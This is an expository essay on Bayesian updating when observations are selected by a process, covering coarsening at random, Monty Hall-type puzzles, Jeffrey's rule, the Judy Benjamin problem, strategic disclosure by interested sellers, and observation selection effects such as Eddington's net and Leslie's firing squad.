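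In 2004, Craig Fox and Jonathan Levav gave business students two versions of the two-children problem and found signs that they were counting possibilities. In one version, Mr. Smith said that at least one of his two children was a boy, and 85% of participants answered 1/2 when asked about "the other child". In the other, he said that his children were not both girls, and 39% answered 1/2 when asked whether both were boys. His two statements are logically equivalent, and neither version specified how he came to make them. Fox and Levav argue that the phrase "the other child" leads people to count two possibilities, a boy or a girl, while the other wording leads them to start with four and remove one.

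These answers do not show whether participants thought about Smith's reasons for speaking. An answer of 1/2 is correct if he described a child at random, but someone who only counted two possibilities for "the other child" would give the same answer. According to Saenen and colleagues, people fail at Monty Hall partly because they make both kinds of mistake. They miscount possibilities, and they overlook that the host's action depends on where the prize is.

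Even children can sometimes consider how a person's knowledge affects what they say. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, children answered a question and then heard a neutral follow-up. Across four experiments, 62 of 112 children changed their answer when the questioner knew the right one, compared with 31 of 112 when the questioner did not. This makes sense if someone who knows the answer is more likely to ask again after a wrong answer than after a right one. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the child is wrong, so the same follow-up is weaker evidence of a mistake.

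## Which ways of making observations satisfy it?

A prisoner who asks the jailer "Will b die?" can condition on the answer alone, because the two possible answers are never both true. The prisoner cannot do this after asking the jailer to name someone who will die. Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random (CAR) holds for every probability distribution over runs exactly when no two possible observations are true in the same world.

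If the possible observations never overlap, only one of them is true in each world. The agent is certain to make it there, so each observation has probability 1 wherever it is true, and CAR holds. If two different observations overlap, both are true in some world w0, and at least one of them, U, is also true in some world w1 where the other is false. Suppose an agent thinks only w0 and w1 are possible, and always makes the other observation in w0. She observes U only in w1, so when she observes it, she learns that w1 is the actual world, although U is true in both.

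A thermometer that always shows the temperature correctly to the nearest degree meets the requirement, because only one reading is correct at a time. If the display sometimes goes blank, the thermometer no longer meets it, because seeing a blank display amounts to observing a trivial truth, which overlaps with every reading. Whether someone can then ignore how she came to see a reading depends on why the display goes blank. If it goes blank more often in the cold, for example, a blank display is evidence of cold.

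### Two observations that overlap

Suppose the agent always makes one of two observations, U1 or U2, and each has some chance of occurring. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR then fails for at least one of them unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the probability that both are true is less than 1, there is a possible world where only one of them is true, say U1. The agent observes U1 there with probability 1.
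2. CAR for U1 requires the same probability in every possible world where U1 is true. So if both statements are true, she also observes U1 with probability 1 and never observes U2.
3. If the probability that both are true is more than 0, there is a possible world where U2 is true but she observes it with probability 0. CAR for U2 then requires probability 0 everywhere, so she never observes U2 at all, which contradicts the assumption that she sometimes does.

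In Monty Hall, "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the car is behind door 1, so no rule for the host could make naive conditioning correct both when he opens door 2 and when he opens door 3.

The result also applies to an agent who either receives a report or hears nothing. Suppose a smoke alarm never sounds without smoke. The alarm sounding corresponds to the statement that there is smoke, and silence corresponds to a trivial truth, so both statements are true when there is smoke. The alarm is certain to stay silent without smoke, so silence could be uninformative only if it were also certain when there is smoke. Silence is therefore evidence against smoke even if the alarm detects only a tenth of fires. If the probability of smoke was 0.2, silence lowers it to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.18.

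### A test for any set of observations

Grünwald and Halpern can test whether CAR is possible because the probabilities of the true observations must sum to 1 in every world. They write a matrix with a row for each possible world and a column for each observation, and enter 1 if the observation is true in that world and 0 if not. CAR is possible if we can assign a non-negative number to each column so that, in every row, the numbers for the columns marked 1 sum to 1. If a column's number can only be 0, CAR holds only if the agent never makes that observation.

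For two overlapping observations with numbers x and y, the matrix is:

| World | U1 | U2 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| only U1 is true | 1 | 0 | x = 1 |
| both are true | 1 | 1 | x + y = 1 |
| only U2 is true | 0 | 1 | y = 1 |

The first and last rows make both numbers 1, so the numbers sum to 2 in the middle row. If the world in the last row is impossible, we can drop that row, but then y is 0 and the agent never observes U2.

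The test has a useful solution for the lost keys if a colleague always says one of "not at home", "not at the office" or "not in the car". Two of these statements are true wherever the keys are, so each pair of numbers must sum to 1. The only solution is 1/2 for each statement, which describes a colleague who tosses a fair coin to decide which wrong place to rule out.

This solution also determines how often the owner hears each statement. If the keys are at home with probability 1/2, at the office with probability 1/3 and in the car with probability 1/6, she hears "not in the car" with probability 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12. She hears "not at the office" with probability 1/3 and "not at home" with probability 1/4. No statement can have a probability above 1/2, whatever her prior.

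If the colleague can make any of the seven consistent statements about the three places, setting all seven numbers to 1/4 is a solution, as in the earlier example. There are many others, since the seven numbers have to satisfy only three equations. For any number of worlds n, each world belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of worlds, so an informant who picks a true statement uniformly at random satisfies CAR.

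If the colleague never says "at home", choosing at random violates CAR, as we saw, but other probabilities satisfy it. He could say each of "nothing new", "not in the car" and "not at the office" with probability 1/3 whenever it is true, and each of "not at home", "at the office" and "in the car" with probability 1/6 whenever it is true. It is hard to think of a reason for a real colleague to speak with these frequencies.

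The prior affects the test only by determining which worlds are possible. So for a given set of worlds and observations, CAR is compatible either with every prior that gives all the worlds positive probability or with none of them.

Grünwald and Halpern also work out every case with exactly three observations, all of which sometimes occur. If we leave aside statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, CAR is possible in only three arrangements:

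- No two of the observations overlap.
- One is always true, and exactly one of the other two is true in each world. An example is someone who hears "rain", "dry" or nothing.
- Exactly two are true in each world, as with the three statements about the keys.

Jaeger gives a quick way to recognize many failures. CAR is impossible if one world allows every observation that another allows, plus at least one more. The probabilities of the shared observations sum to 1 in the world with fewer possible observations, and CAR requires them to be the same in the other world, which leaves no probability for the extra observation. The smoke alarm fails for this reason, because silence is possible with or without smoke but the alarm can sound only if there is smoke.

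CAR can also be impossible when the shortcut reveals no problem. One of Jaeger's examples has six observations and five worlds. We can arrange the observations in a grid with two rows and three columns, and match each world to a different row or column, so that only the observations in that row or column are true in that world. The numbers in each row and each column must add up to 1, so the total for the grid would have to be 2 if we add by rows and 3 if we add by columns.

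Jaeger generalizes this kind of double counting into a complete test. We take any two lists of worlds, allowing repetitions, and count how often each observation is true in each.

- If every count is the same, the lists must have the same length.
- If no count is higher for the first list and at least one is lower, the first list must be shorter.

A process that satisfies CAR and uses all the observations exists exactly when every pair of lists meets these requirements.

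Both tests check whether some process could satisfy CAR, so the actual process can still violate it. For the traveller in Nepal, one solution is that she learns the weather in Boston with probability 1/2, regardless of whether it rains there or whether her lodge has television. But television is her main source of news, so her actual chance of learning the weather depends on whether her lodge has it.

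### Why rankings have no such limits

Plausibility rankings can satisfy the no-extra-information condition for any set of observations. A ranking requires only that at least one observation have surprise 0 in each world, so all the observations that are true in a world can have surprise 0 there, as in the construction for REV4.

Grünwald and Halpern note that nobody had given a condition like CAR that guarantees REV4 for plausibility measures. The identity for differences in rank gives such a condition for rankings. The history must be equally surprising in every world where the conjunction is true. This leaves the comparisons unchanged, and no constraint on sums prevents the condition from being satisfied.

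The impossibility results therefore apply to probabilities, and do not show that an agent who reasons with rankings has made an error. But rankings satisfy the condition so easily partly because they omit differences that affect probabilities. In Monty Hall with a host who tosses a coin, for example, the contestant's ranking omits the 2 to 1 likelihood ratio that makes switching worthwhile.

Such differences can add up. Suppose a witness makes a statement every day for ten days. In world A only p is true, so she always says p. In world B both p and q are true, and she tosses a fair coin each day to choose between them. If she says p every time, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if each day's statement has surprise 0 in both worlds, the total is also 0 in both and the ranking does not change. An agent could instead treat ten heads in a row as surprising, but her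 ranking would then violate REV4.

### Choosing a sensor

We can also approach the problem from the other side, by describing procedures that always produce observations satisfying CAR. Grünwald and Halpern call the simplest one CARgen:

1. Fix a set of sensors. Each sensor has a set of possible readings, exactly one of which is true in each world.
2. Choose one sensor at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the world.
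3. Report its reading.

In any world where a given report is true, its probability is the total probability of choosing a sensor that can produce it. That total is the same in all those worlds, so CAR holds.

The colleague's method of picking one of the four true statements about the keys at random is equivalent to choosing a yes-or-no question at random and reporting the answer, if we count asking nothing as one of the questions. Suppose he chooses with equal probability among four options: asking whether the keys are at home, whether they are at the office, whether they are in the car, or asking nothing. If they are at home, he reports "at home", "not at the office", "not in the car" or "nothing new", each with probability 1/4, just as he would if he picked among the true statements directly.

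Statisticians often deal with a version with two sensors, one that gives the exact value and another that gives nothing. Suppose a drug trial records the change in each patient's blood pressure, but some patients drop out. CAR holds if patients are equally likely to drop out whatever the drug does to their blood pressure. Researchers can then use the patients who stayed to estimate the effect on everyone. Grünwald and Halpern mention a study where this assumption was doubtful, because physicians judged that the treatment affected the dropouts very differently from the patients who stayed.

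CARgen can also produce observations that depend on earlier results. The doctor who does a second test only if the first is positive can get three results: "first negative", "first positive, second negative" and "first positive, second positive". Exactly one of these is true of each patient, so her whole plan counts as one sensor. Jaeger finds that randomized monotone coarsening, where an experimenter asks one question after another, produces exactly the same processes as CARgen, because every random way of choosing the questions is a random choice among complete plans like hers.

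### Discarding readings

CARgen cannot reproduce the statements of the colleague who only rules out places. A sensor that can report "not at home" must also have a reading for when the keys are at home, but none of his three statements is true only when they are at home.

To cover such cases, Grünwald and Halpern extend the procedure by letting the experimenter discard a reading and start again with a newly chosen sensor. The chance of discarding may depend on the sensor and the reading, but the overall chance that a round ends in a discard must be the same in every possible world. They call this version CARgen*.

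In the keys example, suppose the colleague picks one of the three places, each with probability 1/3, and checks whether the keys are there. If they are not, he says so. If they are, he says nothing and picks again from all three places. Wherever the keys are, he has a 1/3 chance in each round of saying nothing and a 1/3 chance of making each of the two true statements. He therefore eventually makes each statement with probability (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, as the matrix test requires.

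The constraint matters because the colleague learns things that he does not report. Suppose he checks the home with probability 1/2 and the other places with probability 1/4 each. He then discards his result with probability 1/2 if the keys are at home, but only 1/4 if they are in the car. If he keeps his result, the probability that he reports "Not at the office" is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2 when the keys are at home and (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3 when they are in the car. Hearing this report therefore favours home over the car by 3 to 2, which the fact alone would not do.

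Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen* produces every process that satisfies CAR and no others. Jaeger reaches the same result with a simpler procedure, propose and test. An informant draws a statement at random, without regard to the world, and reports it if it is true. Otherwise, he draws again. This procedure satisfies CAR as long as the chance of drawing a true statement is the same in every possible world.

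### Does the condition depend on a lucky balance?

Both these procedures need their probabilities to balance exactly, so Jaeger doubts that they occur naturally. Jaeger represents an observation process as a set of independent random devices, such as coins and dice, and a rule that determines the observation from the world and the devices' outcomes. The process is *robust* if it still satisfies CAR after any change to the devices' probabilities that keeps possible outcomes possible and impossible ones impossible.

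CARgen is robust, since CAR holds however likely the experimenter is to choose each sensor. The colleague's coin-toss method is not robust. Suppose he takes the two wrong places alphabetically and rules out the first on heads and the second on tails. If heads has probability 0.6, he says "not at home" with probability 0.4 when the keys are at the office and 0.6 when they are in the car. The statement then favours the car over the office by 3 to 2.

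Jaeger's main theorem is that the robust processes are exactly those that CARgen can produce. Jaeger calls this stronger condition coarsening *completely* at random. It is also equivalent to honesty. A process is honest if, whenever the devices' outcomes lead to the observation U in one world, they also lead to U in every other possible world where U is true. An honest process uses no information about the world beyond what it reports.

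To see why robustness requires honesty, take two worlds where U is true. If the process is not honest, some outcomes of the devices lead to U in the first world only, and others lead to U in the second only. CAR requires these two sets of outcomes to have equal probability. Jaeger proves that if that probability is above 0, a suitable change to the devices makes the two probabilities unequal, so CAR fails.

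Jaeger's version of "missing completely at random" is weaker than the standard one, which statisticians usually consider unrealistically strong. The standard version requires that the pattern of missing values not depend on the patient's results. The doctor who skips the second test after a negative first result violates this requirement but satisfies Jaeger's, because her plan works as a single sensor.

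Gill and Grünwald object to Jaeger's notion of robustness because it treats a fair coin as one arbitrary setting among many. They point out that people make coins and dice to give equal chances, so a process that needs only a uniform choice does not need fine-tuning. Their own procedure uses lists of statements. In each list, the number of true entries, k, is the same in every world, counting repeated statements separately. The informant picks a list at random, independently of the world, and then picks one of its k true entries at random. A sensor is a list with k = 1, and the three statements about the keys form a list with k = 2.

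Gill and Grünwald prove that this procedure also generates exactly the processes that satisfy CAR. The proof treats each process as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the observations. These points form a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and every point is a weighted average of the corners. Each corner corresponds to one list. For three worlds there are six corners, of which five correspond to sensors and one to the colleague who tosses a coin.

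With more worlds, some of the lists become very complicated. One of the corners for five worlds has five statements with probabilities 3/5, 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and no other probabilities for these statements would satisfy CAR. Gill and Grünwald show that, for odd numbers of worlds, the largest k needed grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. It is at least 34 for nine worlds and at least 10,946 for twenty-one. They conclude that lists with a small k may describe some real processes, but they agree with Jaeger that CAR will rarely hold in practice unless it holds completely at random.

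The disagreement matters most when an informant actually uses a lottery. A game-show producer could give the host a fair coin, but a colleague who mentions whichever wrong place comes to mind has no such device to keep his probabilities equal.

### Information that comes in degrees

Some observations only change how likely a statement is. Suppose the owner of the keys hears a muffled message that leaves her with probability 0.4 that they are at home and 0.6 that they are not. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the agent's new probabilities for exclusive and exhaustive statements U1, ..., Un are α1, ..., αn, her new probability for any V is

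α1 Pr(V | U1) + ... + αn Pr(V | Un).

The prior was 1/2 for home, 1/3 for the office and 1/6 for the car, so the office was twice as likely as the car. Jeffrey's rule keeps this ratio and divides the 0.6 into 0.4 for the office and 0.2 for the car.

Grünwald and Halpern find that Jeffrey's rule agrees with sophisticated conditioning under a generalized form of CAR. They assume that the observation is accurate, meaning that each Ui has probability αi given that the agent makes the observation. The observation must then be equally likely in all possible worlds within each Ui, but its probability may differ from one Ui to another. The muffled message may therefore be more likely if the keys are at home, because the 0.4 already accounts for this. But if it is twice as likely with the keys in the car as at the office, the office and the car should have probability 0.3 each.

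Grünwald and Halpern also describe a process that reverses the usual order of events. It first chooses which probabilities to announce, then chooses one of the Ui with those probabilities, and finally chooses a world within that Ui from a fixed distribution. The announcement affects only the choice of Ui, so Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer.

With several pieces of evidence, the right update also depends on what the probabilities describe. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) considers a disease that affects 5% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who do not. Three tests give two positive results and one negative. If all three are independent tests of one patient, multiplying the likelihoods gives a probability of disease of about 0.043. Applying Jeffrey's rule with probability 2/3 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative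 one gives about 0.073, which is the right answer for someone picked at random from three people who took one test each.

Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred colleagues in artificial intelligence and statistics, without saying whether all the tests were on the same person. Seventeen replied. Several multiplied the likelihoods to find the probability of disease, but none used Jeffrey's rule to find that probability.

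### Minimizing relative entropy

Jeffrey's rule does not apply if the agent learns new probabilities for statements that overlap, or learns a conditional probability. A common proposal is that she should adopt the distribution P′ that fits the new information and is closest to her prior P, measured by relative entropy:

Σ P′(w) log(P′(w) / P(w)).

This agrees with ordinary conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule wherever they apply. But Grünwald and Halpern show that in other cases it almost never agrees with sophisticated conditioning, even in a simple setting. In that setting, the agent receives one of two possible messages, and each gives probabilities for the same two statements, U1 and U2, which can be true or false in any combination.

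Minimizing relative entropy multiplies the prior probability of a world by some factor x if U1 is true there and by another factor y if U2 is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Let the factors be x1 and y1 for the first message and x2 and y2 for the second. If the method gave the right answer after both messages, the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each message is, would have to equal the prior. If we combine the rescaling with these weights, the worlds where neither statement is true require the new weights to sum to 1, so we can call them μ and 1 − μ. The other worlds require

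μx1 + (1 − μ)x2 = 1,

μy1 + (1 − μ)y2 = 1,

μx1y1 + (1 − μ)x2y2 = 1.

Subtracting the product of the first two equations from the third gives μ(1 − μ)(x1 − x2)(y1 − y2) = 0. So either x1 = x2 or y1 = y2, and the first two equations show that the shared value must be 1. One of the two statements therefore needs no adjustment of its own, because updating on the other with Jeffrey's rule already gives it its announced probability. This condition fails for almost all pairs of announced probabilities.

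Minimizing relative entropy does better when the agent learns the average result of many independent trials. Grünwald and Halpern note that it then gives nearly the same answer as sophisticated conditioning.

### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the best-known problem for relative entropy in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Blue and Red territory each have a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that it does not know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

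Van Fraassen found that audiences overwhelmingly thought Judy's probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 1/2, and that the two Red areas should now have probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8. But minimizing relative entropy raises the probability of Blue territory to about 0.533. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, point out that it would rise for any announced odds other than 1 to 1. If Judy knew that she was about to hear uneven odds, she could predict the increase before the message arrived.

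Van Fraassen also credits Peter Williams with an objection to the intuitive answer. Suppose headquarters had said that if she was in Red territory, she was certain to be in the Headquarters area. She would then seem to learn only that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that fact leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue territory should be 2/3.

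Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as a true statement about what headquarters believes. They assume that headquarters would have announced its odds for the two Red areas whatever they were, and that Judy starts with a uniform prior over the probability distributions headquarters might have for the four areas. Under this prior, headquarters' odds for the two Red areas are independent of the total probability it gives Red territory. Judy's probability of being in Blue territory therefore stays at 1/2 when she learns the odds.

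This answer depends on what else headquarters might have said, as Grove and Halpern stress. If headquarters would have mentioned Red territory only when it thought she was probably there, the message would be evidence that she was there. But no account of the possible messages could justify the answer from relative entropy, a result that Grünwald and Halpern credit to Teddy Seidenfeld.

The result for two overlapping observations explains what is wrong with Williams's objection. Suppose headquarters knows where Judy is but may say only "if you are in Red territory, you are in the Headquarters area" or "if you are in Red territory, you are in the Second Company area". Both statements are true if she is in Blue territory, which has probability 1/2, so naive conditioning cannot be right for both statements. If headquarters tosses a coin to choose between them when she is in Blue territory, the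 first statement has probability 1/2 there and 1 in the Red Headquarters area. The probability of Blue territory after this statement is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2, as most people expect. It would rise to 2/3 only if headquarters always chose the first statement when Judy was in Blue territory, and then she could infer from the second that she was in Red territory.

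## What happens when a speaker or an instrument selects what is seen?

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. The coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.8, and a listener considers the two equally likely. A reporter who saw every toss tells her truthfully that tosses 2, 5 and 9 landed heads and says nothing about the others.

If she conditions on these three tosses having landed heads, she compares 0.8³ = 0.512 with 0.5³ = 0.125. This favours the biased coin by (0.8/0.5)³, or about 4.1 to 1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

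But suppose the reporter names three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three. There are 120 ways to pick three tosses out of ten, and he is equally likely to name any of them, since neither the coin nor his rule favours any position. The probability of this particular report is therefore the probability of at least three heads, divided by 120.

- If the coin is fair, 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have fewer than three heads. The probability of at least three is 968/1,024, or 0.9453.
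- If the coin is biased, the probability of fewer than three heads is 0.2¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹ + 45 × 0.8² × 0.2⁸, or about 0.0001. The probability of at least three is 0.9999.

The 120 cancels, so the report favours the biased coin by 0.9999/0.9453, or about 1.06 to 1. Its probability rises only to 0.51.

In the odds identity, the three heads still contribute a factor of 4.1, but the reporter's choice contributes a factor of about 0.26. A biased coin usually gives him more heads to choose from, so he is less likely to pick these three. The listener would learn much more if the reporter could not find three heads to name, since that would favour the fair coin by about 700 to 1.

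Other rules give the same words a different weight:

| How the reporter chooses | Probability of the report, fair coin | Probability of the report, biased coin | Odds of biased to fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports on tosses 2, 5 and 9, however they land | 0.125 | 0.512 | 4.1 to 1 |
| names three heads at random | 0.00788 | 0.00833 | 1.06 to 1 |
| names the first three heads | 0.00195 | 0.0000328 | 1 to 60 |
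| names every head | 0.000977 | 0.00000655 | 1 to 149 |

If he names the first three heads, the listener can infer that the six other tosses before the ninth were tails. If he names every head, she can infer that all seven other tosses were tails.

### A speaker with an interest

Speakers often choose what to report because they want the listener to reach a particular conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can't make false statements, but he can leave out things he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who can examine the box can weigh all the signs herself, but one who can't has to consider what the arguer left out.

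Economists have studied what such a buyer can infer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, make essentially the same argument, that a seller who can prove what he knows will end up disclosing all of it.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Every seller has a certificate showing the quality, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 would earn more by showing their certificates. The average quality among the silent sellers would then be 2, so sellers of quality 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers of quality 2 would follow. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller's product has quality 1. Economists call this unravelling.

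Milgrom's proof covers all the qualities at once. A seller can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. If a report ever left it higher, her estimates would on average exceed the one she started with. That cannot happen to a buyer who understands the seller's strategy, just as a Monty Hall contestant's probability cannot rise on average. The seller's report must therefore lead to the same estimate as full disclosure.

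The reporter with the coin would be in this position if he wanted the listener to think the coin was biased and could name as many heads as he liked. Changing one toss from tails to heads multiplies the odds of bias by 4, so he would name every head. If he named only three, the listener could conclude that the other seven tosses landed tails.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favourable, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When the coin reporter may name only three tosses, the listener learns nothing from this inference about the other seven, because no toss can be better than heads. Her odds remain 1.06 to 1.

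With finer data, the items the seller shows do limit the others. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has lower lifetime costs. Suppose instead that he has ten test scores between 0 and 1 for a furnace. A poor furnace's scores are spread evenly, while a good furnace's scores have density 2x at each score x, so high scores are more common. He shows scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Taken alone, these favour a good furnace by 1.8 × 1.7 × 1.6, or about 4.9 to 1. But if they are his best three, the other seven are all at most 0.8, which has probability 0.8⁷ = 0.21 for a poor furnace and 0.64⁷ = 0.044 for a good one. This reduces the odds to about 1.03 to 1.

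### When silence is ambiguous

For unravelling to occur, buyers have to know that the seller has something to disclose. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the study of cases where they do not know this to work by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. Suppose half of the sellers have no certificate and cannot prove that they have none. Sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 can then hide among them. The average quality of the silent sellers is

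(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 2.57.

Sellers with certificates for quality 3 or more still show them, but buyers can no longer infer from silence that the quality is the worst. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the same obstacle in a range of models, where the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. Honest sellers make silence less suspicious. If half of the sellers with certificates always showed them, the average quality of the silent sellers would rise to 2.75.

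Full disclosure also requires disclosure to be cheap enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives an exact condition. Full disclosure is possible in equilibrium only if every seller, after paying to disclose, does at least as well as he would if he stayed silent and buyers assumed the worst. In the example, a seller of quality 2 who paid 1.2 to publish a certificate would be left with 0.8. He could get 1 by staying silent even if buyers assumed the worst, so he would not publish it.

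A seller has a reason to prove every small advantage when buyers adjust how much they pay or buy. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that this incentive can disappear when buyers have only a few options. Suppose a buyer can only take one item at a fixed price or walk away, and she buys if she expects the quality to be at least 3.2. If sellers of quality 2 to 5 all prove only that their quality is at least 2, she expects 3.5 and buys. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 gain nothing by proving more, so sellers of quality 2 also make a sale.

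A seller with a large dataset can also choose how much of it to show. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender can imitate any distribution of results by dropping observations, and the receiver does not know how many there were to begin with. For example, a sender with 50 heads and 50 tails from a fair coin could drop 37 or 38 of the tails to make it look as if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, but would then have only about 62 tosses to report. A receiver who knows that there were at most 100 tosses should therefore give more weight to a report of 80 heads and 20 tails than to one of 40 heads and 10 tails, although the proportions are the same.

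If the sender can keep experimenting in secret, even the number of results he reports may carry little information. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a receiver's naive belief as the belief she would hold if she thought the sender had disclosed the results of every experiment. Under that assumption, three reported heads would favour the biased coin by 4.1 to 1. But a sender who tosses until he has three heads, and reports only those, can produce this report with either coin, so she learns nothing from it about which coin he tossed.

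All these inferences require the listener to know what the speaker wants. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts ask whether competition between speakers can protect a listener who does not know this or fails to think it through. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may need only one speaker. Competition does not generally protect a listener who lacks these advantages, but it can if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, if one reporter names every head and another every tail, even a listener who takes each report at face value learns how all ten tosses landed.

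### Can the listener do the calculation?

In his 2020 essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued that reasoning about why a speaker said something can be impossible to compute. The difficulty does not depend on the speaker being complicated, and it can arise even if the listener can predict the next statement. Demski considers a listener with four properties:

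- She gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
- She trusts the speaker, so she is certain of X given that the speaker claims X.
- Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never sum to more than 1.
- A computer program could calculate all her probabilities.

Demski's proof sketch shows that the listener cannot have all four. One possible speaker slowly lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. After hearing enough statements that fit this pattern, the listener may give a probability above 1/2 to this being the speaker she is hearing. She then expects every theorem to appear eventually, and because she trusts the speaker, she must already give each theorem a probability above 1/2. Any statement that the axioms refute must then have a probability below 1/2, because its negation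 is a theorem. A program that calculated her probabilities could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, but logicians have proved that no program can do this.

The theorem applies to a listener who considers endless lists of statements of unlimited complexity. It does not affect the coin example, which has 1,024 possible sequences and takes a few lines to calculate. The speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem, so nothing stays hidden in the long run. The problem arises when the listener combines an open-ended model of what the speaker will say with complete trust that the speaker's statements are true. When the speaker selects what to say, the listener needs such a model to consider what the speaker would have said in other circumstances.

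A reply, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, raises a more practical difficulty. News sources belong to two camps, each trying to persuade us. We don't know how reliable each source is, but we know that some in each camp report accurately but select which facts to report. If we come to accept one camp's view, we will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable.

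This does not by itself show that Bayesian reasoning fails. If the evidence for the two camps is evenly balanced, an agent can give each camp's account a probability of 1/2. A commenter on *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* asks for a mathematical definition of the network of sources and a proof of impossibility. The same discussion includes the point that readers can often check the text of a law, a court ruling or a scientific paper.

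Such checks help most if the reader chooses which claims to check. Suppose 90% of one camp's claims are true and 50% of the other's are, but she does not know which camp is which. If she picks one of a camp's claims at random and finds it is true, the odds that this is the more reliable camp rise by a factor of 1.8. If it is false, they fall by a factor of 5. If the camp picked the claim, it could choose one it knew was true, and she would learn almost nothing from the check.

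### What a net can catch

Instruments select what is seen without anyone intending to favor a conclusion. In 1939, the astronomer Arthur Eddington used the example of a fishing net that cannot hold fish smaller than its mesh. Suppose someone catches five fish with such a net, all longer than the mesh size, and wants to know whether all the fish in the pond are this long or only half are.

With an ordinary net that is equally likely to catch any fish, the probability of catching five long fish is 1 if all the fish are long and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 if half are. The catch therefore favours "all" over "half" by 32 to 1. If the net can hold only long fish and is certain to bring up five, the probability is 1 in both cases, so the catch is no evidence for either hypothesis.

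A net can also fall between these extremes. If it holds every long fish it meets but only a quarter of the short ones, 80% of the fish it catches in a half-and-half pond will be long. The probability of catching five long fish there is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the catch favours "all" by about 3 to 1.

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, stipulates that the pond has enough fish for every throw to catch one, and this matters. Suppose instead that each throw meets exactly one fish at random, and that a short fish slips through and leaves the net empty. The probability that five throws bring up five fish is then 1 if all the fish are long and 1/32 if half are. The odds are 32 to 1 again, even though the net cannot hold a short fish, because having no empty throws is evidence that there are few short fish.

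Kotzen shows that the choice of net can be evidence too. Suppose an assistant knows whether the pond has mostly large or mostly small fish, and wants the catch to come from the majority. He provides a net with large holes if most fish are large and a net with small holes if most are small. If he brings the net with large holes, that shows that most of the fish are large. This net is bound to catch a large fish, so the catch adds no further evidence. Someone who compared only the probabilities of the catch given the net would miss the evidence from the choice of net.

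Kotzen's solution is to compare how probable each hypothesis makes the catch and the net together. If E is the catch, I is the information about how it came about, and H is a hypothesis, then

Pr(E ∧ I | H) = Pr(E | H ∧ I) × Pr(I | H).

In Eddington's case, the last factor is the same for both hypotheses because the fisher's choice of net does not depend on the pond. The assistant's choice makes that factor differ between the hypotheses.

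### Surviving a firing squad

In 1989 the philosopher John Leslie introduced a case where the selection removes the observer instead of the fish. A prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds he is still alive. He could not have observed that he was dead. Does his survival still give him evidence that the squad meant to miss?

Suppose the probability that the squad had orders to miss was 0.01, and that he had a 0.001 chance of surviving if it did not. Then

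Pr(orders to miss | alive) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91.

If he treats his survival as background, he should put the probability of orders to miss at 0.91, not 0.01. The argument that he learns nothing is that, given that he is alive to make observations, he is certain to observe that he is alive whatever the squad's orders were, so both hypotheses have likelihood 1. Those likelihoods are correct, but he has to start from the probability of orders to miss given that he survived. That probability is 0.91 because it already takes his survival into account, and likelihoods of 1 leave it unchanged.

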